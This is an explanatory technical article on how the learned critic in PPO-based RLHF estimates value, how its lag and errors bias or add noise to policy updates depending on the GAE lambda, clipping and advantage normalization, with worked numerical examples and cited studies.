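# How learned critics lose track of the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

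## What is the critic in RLHF meant to estimate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a finished response and returns a score. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces responses and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

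In the classic form of the method, this last stage also uses another network, the critic, which takes a partly written response and predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. The algorithm compares the actual reward with this prediction, then makes responses that beat the prediction more likely and those that fell short less likely. The comparison is only as good as the prediction, and the correct prediction depends on the language model, which changes with every update.

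### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, or actor. It picks token $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where the state, or prefix, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the algorithm usually known as PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to train InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT later followed with small changes. Their reward came from human preferences: contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from the rankings. One round of PPO,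 with InstructGPT's settings, runs like this:

1. The policy writes 512 responses to prompts from the training set.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a single score. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it.
3. The critic predicts the coming reward at every token of every response. The algorithm combines rewards and predictions into advantages, which estimate how much better each token was than the policy's average choice at that point.
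4. The policy takes gradient steps that raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of the rest. InstructGPT's 512 responses went into eight minibatches of 64, each used once.
5. The critic takes gradient steps that bring its predictions closer to the rewards just observed.

The updated policy then generates a new batch. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses, or about 500 rounds and 4,000 policy updates. Many implementations add the policy and critic losses together and take the last two steps at once. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts four models: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic, which is itself a large language model.

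With the penalty included, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty (0.02 for InstructGPT). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same formula, partly to keep the policy from producing text too unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. Implementations usually charge the penalty token by token, so the critic's forecast covers the final score minus the penalties still to come. The formulas below are simplest without it, with all the reward arriving after the last token.

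### Value and advantage

The quantity that the critic should predict is the true value of a prefix:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k .$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward after token $k$, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The true value is the average reward the current policy would earn if it finished the response from this prefix many times. RLHF normally sets $\gamma = 1$, as both OpenAI projects did, because the reward belongs to the whole response and there is no reason to discount it for arriving at the end. With a single final reward $R$, the sum $G_t$ then equals $R$.

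The advantage of a token is the gain over that average:

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

Adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. So when a token brings no immediate reward, its advantage is the value of the prefix with the token minus the value of the prefix without it.

For example, suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. At some prefix, the policy picks token A with probability 0.75 and token B with probability 0.25. If 60% of the continuations after A succeed and 20% of those after B do, the value of the prefix is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Token A then has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, and token B has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each token.

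In its simplest form, the policy update follows the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$, where $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The gradient is the direction that makes the token more likely, and the advantage sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. Using the raw reward in place of the advantage would make the updates much noisier. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prefix reduces the noise without changing the average update, and the critic's prediction serves as that baseline.

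PPO puts a limit on the push. Its clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}} .$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability, $p_t^{\text{new}}$, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, $p_t^{\text{old}}$. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho_t$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, and a token with a negative advantage stops once $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, InstructGPT's setting, a token with a positive advantage that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing above 0.12. Schulman and colleagues added this limit because they wanted to reuse each batch for several updates, which often ruined the policy without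 it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where the simulator supplies the reward, the clipped version scored 0.82 and the version with no limit scored −0.39, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping restrains how far one batch can move the policy, but the advantage still determines the direction.

### From predictions to advantages

Nobody knows the true values, so PPO has to build advantages out of the critic's predictions $V_\phi$ and the rewards it observed. The usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from work on simulated control, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the one-step surprise at each token,

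$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell\, \delta_{t+\ell} .$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the estimate comes from observed reward and how much from the critic's own later predictions. Using those predictions in place of reward is known as bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 0$ only the next prediction counts. At the other end, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, a single final reward $R$ and a value of zero once the response is over, the sum collapses:

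$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \left[r_k + V_\phi(s_{k+1}) - V_\phi(s_k)\right] = R - V_\phi(s_t).$$

Every prediction after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these predictions cancel, leaving the reward minus the critic's prediction at that prefix. In the example above, a response that goes through token A and succeeds gives A an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that fails gives −0.5. Each estimate is far off, but over many responses, 60% of which succeed, they average to the correct +0.1.

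Settings below 1 reduce this noise but let the critic's errors bias the policy update. The dependence on the critic grows quickly with response length. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{99}$, about 0.6%, in the advantage of the first token of a 100-token response.

The critic learns by regression. Its loss is the mean squared gap between prediction and target over all $N$ tokens in the batch,

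$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\right)^2, \qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t),$$

where $\phi_{\text{old}}$ marks the critic as it was when the batch came in. The $\lambda$ in this target need not be the one in the policy's advantages. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe a variant that separates the two, typically with the critic's $\lambda$ at 1. An actor lambda and a critic lambda are then two different settings.

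When the critic's $\lambda$ is 1, the target at every token is $R$, so a response that goes wrong halfway and ends with a reward of 0 has a target of 0 even at its first token. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true value can still change along the response. The critic can learn this value because the mean of a set of outcomes is the prediction with the lowest squared error. For example, if half the responses that pass through a prefix earn 1 and half earn 0, the best prediction is 0.5. But a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the critic usually trains on only one outcome for it and has to infer the average from similar prefixes.

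### What people want, the score, and the forecast

What people want from an answer, the reward model's score and the critic's prediction are three different things that are easily confused. What people want is not part of the training system. The score is a learned stand-in for it, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was used in training 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

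The critic predicts the score that the reward model will give the finished text. A perfect critic would predict that score accurately even when the score is misguided, so critic error and faults in the reward model are separate problems. The reward model gives the same finished text the same score regardless of who wrote it, but the critic makes its prediction from unfinished text, so the prediction depends on which policy will complete it. A half-finished proof may have an expected score of 0.9 if a strong policy will finish it and 0.2 if a weak one will.

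Much recent work uses no reward model. In mathematics and coding tasks, an automatic check can supply a verifiable reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The critic still predicts the reward, which is now the result of the check instead of a reward model's score. Li and colleagues trained their language models on verifiable rewards, as did Wei and colleagues in their mathematics experiments. These measurements therefore concern critics that predict correctness, and extending them to human preferences requires further argument.

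### How critics entered RLHF

RLHF inherited the critic from PPO, which had been used in robotics and games. An earlier project on tuning language models to human preferences used one network for both the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, used a separate Transformer for the critic because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They initialized the critic with the reward model's parameters, a natural choice because the reward model already scores finished summaries. This choice helps explain why readers confuse the critic with the reward model.

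Ouyang and colleagues kept this design and let responses run to 1,000 tokens. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a critic of the same size, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have reached a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic, and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. According to Lambert, starting the critic from the reward model became standard, and at least one later project, Tülu 3, did the same when training with verifiable rewards.

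Many pipelines have since dropped the critic. Group-relative methods sample several responses to the same prompt and judge each against the others. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clipping and penalty toward the starting model, but replaces the critic's separate advantage for each token with one number for the whole response. Wei and colleagues write that after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO, open-source developers largely abandoned critics, citing their memory use, complexity and unreliable value estimates. They also see interest in critics returning, since researchers have reported strong results against GRPO with several newer methods that use them.

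### Why the forecast goes out of date

The true value depends on the policy $\pi$, so every policy update changes what the critic should predict, even if the reward model never changes. If an update in the two-token example raises the probability of token A from 0.75 to 0.9, the value of the prefix rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The prediction of a critic that was exactly right before the update is now 0.06 too low. In real training, the success rates after A and B would also shift, because the update changes the policy's probabilities for later tokens.

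A reward model trains once on a fixed set of human choices, at least until someone collects more. The critic's targets come from responses the current policy has just written. They always lag slightly behind the policy, because the responses in a batch were written before the updates made with that batch. Some implementations also slow the critic with an optional clip that limits how far a prediction can move from its earlier value in one round.

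An outdated forecast is only one of the ways a critic can be wrong. The word drift covers two different failures, which become distinct once the total error is split in two:

$$V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s) = \underbrace{V_\phi(s) - V_{\phi^*(\pi)}(s)}_{\text{lag}} + \underbrace{V_{\phi^*(\pi)}(s) - V^\pi(s)}_{\text{remaining error}} .$$

Here $\phi^*(\pi)$ denotes the parameters the critic would converge to if the policy $\pi$ were held fixed and the critic kept training. These parameters give the best critic for that policy that the network and training method can reach. Lag, or tracking error, is the distance from the current critic to this best critic. The remaining error is what the best critic still gets wrong, perhaps because the network is too small, there is too little data, or the training targets are biased.

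Suppose the critic in the example still predicts 0.50, and further training on the frozen policy would bring it to 0.54. Then 0.04 of the 0.06 shortfall is lag and 0.02 is remaining error. Training the critic faster or the policy more slowly reduces the lag but not the remaining error. The two can also have opposite signs, so a critic can look accurate at one moment in training only because the two errors cancel.

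Measuring any of this requires the true value, or something close to it. The rewards in the training batch will not do for a single prefix, because each prefix comes with one outcome, which may be 0 or 1 where the value is 0.56. Researchers instead go back to a prefix, let the same policy finish the response $K$ times, and average the rewards:

$$\hat{V}^\pi_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_t^{(k)} .$$

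The Monte Carlo value of a prefix is the average reward over $K$ continuations sampled from it. When the reward is 0 or 1, this is the continuations' success rate, and its standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, where $V$ is the true value. Near a value of 0.5, 16 continuations give a standard error of about 0.12, too large to detect a gap of 0.06 at one prefix, while 400 reduce it to 0.025. Each continuation requires generating the rest of the response and scoring it with a reward model, so the computation grows quickly for long responses. Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo values as a diagnostic, at selected points in selected responses.

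Apart from sampling noise, the gap between a critic's estimate and a Monte Carlo value is the critic's total error. To measure how much of that error comes from the critic lagging behind a changing policy, researchers can freeze the policy, keep training the critic on fresh responses from it, and then measure the gap again. The amount by which the gap shrinks is the error due to lag.

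## How does an error in the critic change the policy?

The critic's predictions affect the policy only through the advantages. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward $R$ after the last token, the GAE sum rearranges into a form that shows every place where a prediction enters:

$$\hat{A}_t = \underbrace{\lambda^{T-t} R}_{\text{observed reward}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1} V_\phi(s_{t+j})}_{\text{bootstrapped predictions}} - \underbrace{V_\phi(s_t)}_{\text{baseline}} .$$

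An error in the baseline makes the policy update noisier but leaves its average unchanged. An error in the bootstrapped predictions shifts the average, which can make the policy favor the worse of two tokens no matter how many responses it trains on. This algebra is the same for a reward model's score and a verifiable reward until clipping is applied.

### A wrong baseline adds only noise

The starting point is the policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for reinforcement learning in general. It gives the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to raise the expected reward $J$:

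$$\nabla J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy reaches prefix $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after adding token $a$ to it. For a language model, the proof starts from the fact that a prefix's value is the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the policy's probabilities. By the product rule, the gradient of this value has one part from the change in those probabilities and another from the change in the longer prefixes' values. The same rule applies to each longer prefix until the end of the response, where the reward is fixed, so its gradient is zero. Adding up the parts gives the theorem.

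The formula has no term for how an update changes $d^\pi$, so tokens sampled from the policy are enough to estimate the gradient. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the estimate is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ over those tokens.

Now subtract from $Q^\pi$ any number $b(s)$ that depends only on the prefix. Its average contribution at that prefix is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

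The token probabilities sum to 1, so the changes an update makes to them sum to zero. A number $b$ that multiplies all these changes equally therefore cancels out, even if it is badly wrong. Sutton and colleagues point out that the choice of $b$ can still substantially affect the variance of the gradient estimate, and they recommend the best available approximation of the true value.

The proof also holds for a baseline that uses more than the prefix if, given the prefix, the extra information is independent of the next token (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *LE CRITIQUE*). The critic's input can therefore include a reference answer that the policy never receives, but not the later tokens of the response or the reward they earned, because both can depend on the token whose advantage is being computed.

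At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. If responses are sampled from the current policy, the expected update is correct for any critic.

A small example shows the cost in noise. At some prefix, the policy picks token C or token D with equal probability, then writes one more token and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Half the responses through C succeed and 70% of those through D do, so the prefix has a true value of 0.6. Consider the logit of C, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. A response through C pushes this logit by half its advantage, and a response through D pushes it by minus half its advantage. With a baseline $b$, the average push is

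$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(0.5-b) - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(0.7-b) = -0.05.$$

The baseline cancels out of the average update, so the policy still learns to use C less. But the variance of the update from a single response is 0.0575 when the critic correctly predicts 0.6 and 0.080 when it predicts 0.9, so training with the worse critic takes about 39% more responses to get an equally precise update.

### Below lambda 1, later errors bias the update

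Let $e(s) = V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error at prefix $s$, including both the lag and the remaining error. These two parts affect the policy update only through their sum.

If every prediction were exact, the estimated advantage would average to the true advantage at any $\lambda$, because the true value of a prefix equals the average true value one token later and all surprises after the current token average to zero. An imperfect critic adds errors to this. In the GAE sum, the error at a later prefix $s_{t+j}$ appears once at the end of a one-step surprise, with weight $\lambda^{j-1}$, and once at the start of the next, with weight $-\lambda^{j}$. The difference is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{j-1}$. The value after the last token is zero by definition and carries no error, which leaves

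$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t,a_t\right] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1} e(s_{t+j}) \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\right].$$

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a general discount. The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same whichever token $a_t$ is chosen, so it cancels by the baseline proof. The sum remains because every later prefix contains $a_t$, and the critic's error on those prefixes can depend on $a_t$.

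Suppose the critic in the example correctly predicts 0.6 at the start and 0.7 after D, but predicts 0.8 after C, where the true value is 0.5. Only one prefix lies between the choice and the end of the response, so the error of 0.3 enters C's advantage with weight $1-\lambda$.

| Actor lambda | Expected advantage of C | Expected advantage of D | Average push on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.025 |
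| 0.95 | −0.085 | +0.1 | −0.046 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.05 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the update makes the worse token more likely. Both tokens have positive advantages, but their probabilities sum to 1, so the token with the larger advantage gains probability and the other loses it. The policy therefore learns to write text that the critic overrates. More data would not help, because with ten thousand responses the update would only settle closer to +0.025. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* treats such bias as a worse problem than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

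The size of a critic's error is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms the policy. If the critic had also overrated the prefix after D by 0.3, the two errors would have canceled and the update would have been correct at every $\lambda$. Sutton and colleagues made a similar point about learned advantages, which need to be accurate about the relative values of the actions in each state but not their absolute values.

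Even an error that is the same at every prefix can do harm if responses differ in length. A constant error $c$ contributes $c(1-\lambda^{T-t})$ to a token's advantage, and the magnitude of this contribution grows with the number of tokens that follow. With $c = -0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the contribution is −0.04 if ten more tokens follow and −0.099 if a hundred do. A critic that is too pessimistic everywhere therefore favors tokens that lead to an early end, while one that is too optimistic favors long responses. Lag could make the critic too pessimistic if the policy improved on most prompts and the critic's predictions rose more slowly.

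Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the variance of the policy update. If the critic in the example were exact, then at $\lambda = 0$ every response, through C or D, would push C's logit by exactly −0.05, with no variance. At $\lambda = 1$ the same critic gives a variance of 0.0575, because each push depends on whether that response succeeded. On simulated robots, a $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, while $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias. Whether a lower $\lambda$ helps a language model depends on whether the critic is accurate enough for the reduction in variance to outweigh the added bias.

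### Long responses magnify the problem

In the two-token example with $\lambda = 0.95$, the wrong prediction takes away only 0.015 of the 0.1 that separates C from the average, because the reward arrives one token later and keeps 95% of the weight. In a long response, the critic's later predictions have most of the weight in an early token's advantage, because the reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ and those predictions share the other $1-\lambda^{T-t}$.

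| Tokens between choice and reward | Weight of reward, λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

*VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance report on training models for long mathematical reasoning, argues against a fixed $\lambda$ using the entry for 100 tokens at 0.95, $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. When the reward is 100 tokens away, more than half of the weight goes to the critic's predictions for the next 14 prefixes, which all end long before the answer can be checked.

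Suppose the policy in the example writes a long continuation after C or D, and the critic overrates every prefix that contains C by 0.3, perhaps because C opens a line of argument that looks promising but usually fails. The expected advantage of C is then $-0.1 + 0.3(1-0.95^n)$, where $n$ is the number of later prefixes. It becomes positive at 8 prefixes and exceeds D's +0.1 at 22. By 100 it is close to +0.2, its value at $\lambda = 0$.

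The worst case behaves the same way. Su and colleagues prove that, for fresh samples and a critic fixed in advance, the bias of the average update per token is at most

$$G\,(1-\lambda^{H-1})\,\max_s |e(s)|,$$

where $H$ is the length of the response, $G$ limits the size of $\nabla\log\pi$, and $\gamma = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the bound is zero, as is their coupling coefficient, which measures how strongly critic and policy errors feed each other. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens, the factor in the middle is 0.994, against 1 at $\lambda = 0$. For responses of that length or more, then, 0.95 offers almost no protection in the worst case compared with relying entirely on the next prediction.

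A perfect critic gives the correct expected update at any $\lambda$, so a small weight on the reward does not by itself introduce bias. The critic's predictions carry the information about the reward back to the early tokens. *TPPO* (2026), a study of language-model reasoning, argues that because a smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on nearby changes in value, accurate predictions could give better credit to single tokens when the outcome is many steps away. But when the predictions are wrong, nothing else corrects the early tokens' advantages. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), who trained models on mathematics with verifiable rewards, likewise warn in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that systematic critic error can dominate the signal for early tokens.

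The default of 0.95 came from tasks where this danger was smaller. In simulated robotics and Atari games, rewards arrive throughout an episode, so an action's nearby consequences enter its advantage at close to full weight. A language model usually gets its whole score at the end of its response. One remedy is to raise $\lambda$ with the response length $L$, as *VAPO* does with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$. The reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value Qi and colleagues chose, it is about 8%, so the critic still supplies more than nine tenths of the weight.

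### Can any value function be plugged in?

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict all this in their influential paper, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They recommended training the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and the policy with a smaller value such as 0.95, again for mathematics with verifiable rewards. They justified using different values by arguing that an arbitrary value function in the policy's advantages adds no bias to the policy gradient.

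Their argument is in the paper's equation 8. With a single final reward and an arbitrary value function $\bar V$, it amounts to

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi\,\hat{A}_t\right] &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\log\pi\Big((1-\lambda)\sum_{j}\lambda^{j-1}\bar V(s_{t+j}) + \lambda^{T-t}R - \bar V(s_t)\Big)\Big] \\ &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\log\pi\Big((1-\lambda)\sum_{j}\lambda^{j-1}\bar V(s_{t+j}) + \lambda^{T-t}R\Big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

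Both steps are valid. The first rearranges the GAE sum, and the second uses the baseline proof to drop $\bar V(s_t)$. But the conclusion does not follow, because $\bar V$ still appears inside the sum in the last line. Yuan and colleagues write the terms of the sum as multi-step returns $G_{t:t+h}$, a notation that does not show the value function they contain.

The example contradicts the claim, which implies that the true values and the faulty critic produce the same average update. At $\lambda = 0$, the average update changes C's logit by −0.05 with the true values and by +0.025 with the faulty critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the changes are −0.05 and −0.046. The two agree only at $\lambda = 1$, where the sum is zero. The derivation shows only that changing the value function at the current prefix, while keeping its later predictions fixed, does not affect the average update.

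Read more charitably, the advice to use different $\lambda$ values for the actor and critic can still be defended. The policy's bias depends on the critic's errors, not directly on the $\lambda$ used to train it, so the mismatch itself adds no bias. If training with $\lambda = 1$ makes the critic more accurate, the bias shrinks. That is a good reason to separate the two settings, but it depends on the critic being accurate, so the choice of $\lambda$ is not "arbitrary". *VAPO*, which appeared a month later with Yue as its corresponding author, says that with a fixed policy $\lambda$ of 0.95, potentially biased bootstrapping terms dominate the advantages of long responses. This agrees with the error formula but not with the earlier claim.

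### Reused batches

The result at $\lambda = 1$ assumes that the current policy wrote the responses, that the critic's parameters do not depend on them, and that the gradient uses the raw advantage. PPO meets these conditions at the first gradient step on a batch. At that step, the probability ratio is 1 for every token, and Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order. InstructGPT took eight steps per batch, so for the last seven, the responses came from a slightly older policy.

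Reuse alone does not make baseline errors harmful, because PPO's probability ratio restores the cancellation:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

However, the ratio corrects only the probability of the current token. The old policy also wrote the prefix and the tokens after it, so the reward reflects how well the old policy would finish. At $\lambda = 1$, this adds a bias that even a perfect critic cannot remove.

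The order of the updates also matters. If the critic trains on a batch before the algorithm computes that batch's advantages, the critic's predictions contain information about the batch's rewards, and the baseline no longer depends on the prefix alone. In the extreme case, the critic memorizes the outcome of every response, so $R - V_\phi(s_t)$ is zero everywhere and the policy learns nothing. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* avoids this by computing advantages with the old critic, as does the usual PPO round. Recomputing advantages between passes over a batch partly reintroduces the problem.

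### Clipping

With clipping, errors in the baseline can again bias the policy gradient. Whether PPO drops a sample from the gradient depends on the sign of its advantage, and hence on the reward. The baseline then multiplies only the remaining samples, whose contributions need not sum to zero.

In the example, suppose that earlier steps on a batch have wrongly raised C's probability from 0.5 to 0.62, so the ratio is 1.24 for C and 0.76 for D. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, clipping removes the gradient from successes through C and failures through D. The remaining samples, failures through C and successes through D, push C's logit down by an average of 0.137 if the baseline is 0.6 and 0.123 if it is 0.9. Without clipping, the average push would be 0.047 with either baseline, so the critic's error would only add noise. With clipping, the error also weakens the average correction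 by about a tenth.

The kind of reward affects how easily a critic error can change which samples PPO clips. With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, $\lambda = 1$ and predictions strictly between 0 and 1, every success has a positive advantage and every failure has a negative one. The sign can be wrong only if a prediction leaves that range, which Qi and colleagues observed when the critic's output had no bounds. Scores from a reward model are continuous, so even a prediction within their range can give the advantage the wrong sign. If a response scores 0.3 where the true value is 0.2, a critic that predicts 0.4 changes the advantage from +0.1 to −0.1.

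Su and colleagues measured these effects in toy tasks small enough to calculate every expectation exactly, with rewards set by the task's rules. In a two-step task at $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic added no bias on fresh samples, and batches of 64 left only a random error of about 0.008. With data from an older policy and clipping active, a bias of 0.080 remained. In an eight-step task with 64 updates per batch and $\lambda = 0.5$, they compared the clipping decisions with those that an exact critic would have produced. The decisions differed for 1.6% of steps with a slow-learning critic and for 0.14% with one that learned ten times faster. The final returns were nearly equal, at 6.02 with the slower critic and 6.00 with the faster one. The experiment confirms the mechanism but gives little reason to expect it to have a large effect, at least in a task of this size.

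An unbiased starting point did not guarantee stable training in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. Training became stable when they replaced PPO's clipping rule, which limits the probability ratio, with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. Since $\lambda$ stayed at 1, this suggests that the clipping rule caused the collapse. Training became unstable again when they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, which is consistent with the bias formula, though a collapse in training reward does not reveal which errors caused it.

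### Normalized advantages

Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch before the policy update:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation. Su and colleagues exclude this step from their theorem because it would need its own bias term.

Subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one, which Qi and colleagues say hampers exploration. But the baseline proof implies that subtracting a constant from every advantage does not change the average unclipped update, except through each sample's own small contribution to the mean $\bar A$. The sign change matters mainly because it changes which samples PPO clips.

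Division by $\sigma_A$ has a more direct effect. It keeps the advantages, and therefore the updates, from shrinking as they should when the policy approaches its best performance. If half of all responses succeed and the critic correctly predicts 0.5 everywhere, the standard deviation at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.5 and the division doubles each advantage. If 99% succeed and the critic predicts 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the division multiplies each advantage by ten. Sampling noise and critic error grow by the same factor, at a stage when the policy has little left to learn. In the test with 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues found that normalized advantages grew during training. Without normalization, the model reached a similar training reward and did better on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems it had not trained on.

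## When is a critic guaranteed to keep up with a changing policy?

A critic's lag depends on how fast it learns relative to the policy. Researchers have proved that the lag vanishes in two-timescale algorithms, where the critic takes larger steps than the policy, if the ratio of the critic's step size to the policy's grows without limit. Their theorems assume a bounded reward from a fixed rule, so they apply to both a reward model's scores and verifiable rewards. They also assume much simpler critics than a language model, usually a table of values or a weighted sum of fixed features. Researchers who added experiments used small simulated tasks.

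### Lag and noise in a single prediction

Suppose the critic predicts one number, and the true value rises by $d$ at every training step because the policy is improving. At each step the critic closes a fraction $b$ of the gap $g_t$ between its prediction and the true value, so

$$g_{t+1} = (1-b)\,g_t + d .$$

The gap stops changing when the amount the critic closes in each step, $bg$, equals the amount the value moves, $d$, so the steady lag is $d/b$. With $d = 0.001$ and $b = 0.01$, the lag is 0.1, and a critic that starts out exactly right comes within 5% of that lag after about 300 steps. Raising $b$ to 0.1 reduces the lag to 0.01. Longer training does not reduce the lag while the value keeps rising, but halving the policy's speed or doubling the critic's halves it.

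A real critic cannot simply take a large $b$, because it never observes the true value. It observes a reward $R_t$ that equals the true value only on average, and its update is $v_{t+1} = v_t + b(R_t - v_t)$. The prediction is then a weighted average of past rewards, with weights $b$, $b(1-b)$, $b(1-b)^2$ and so on, going back in time. A small $b$ averages over many rewards, most of them from older policies. A large $b$ relies on a few recent ones, so luck has more influence. If each reward has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction settles at $b\sigma^2/(2-b)$. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a true value near 0.5, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25, which gives these errors for $d = 0.001$:

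| Fraction closed per step, b | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
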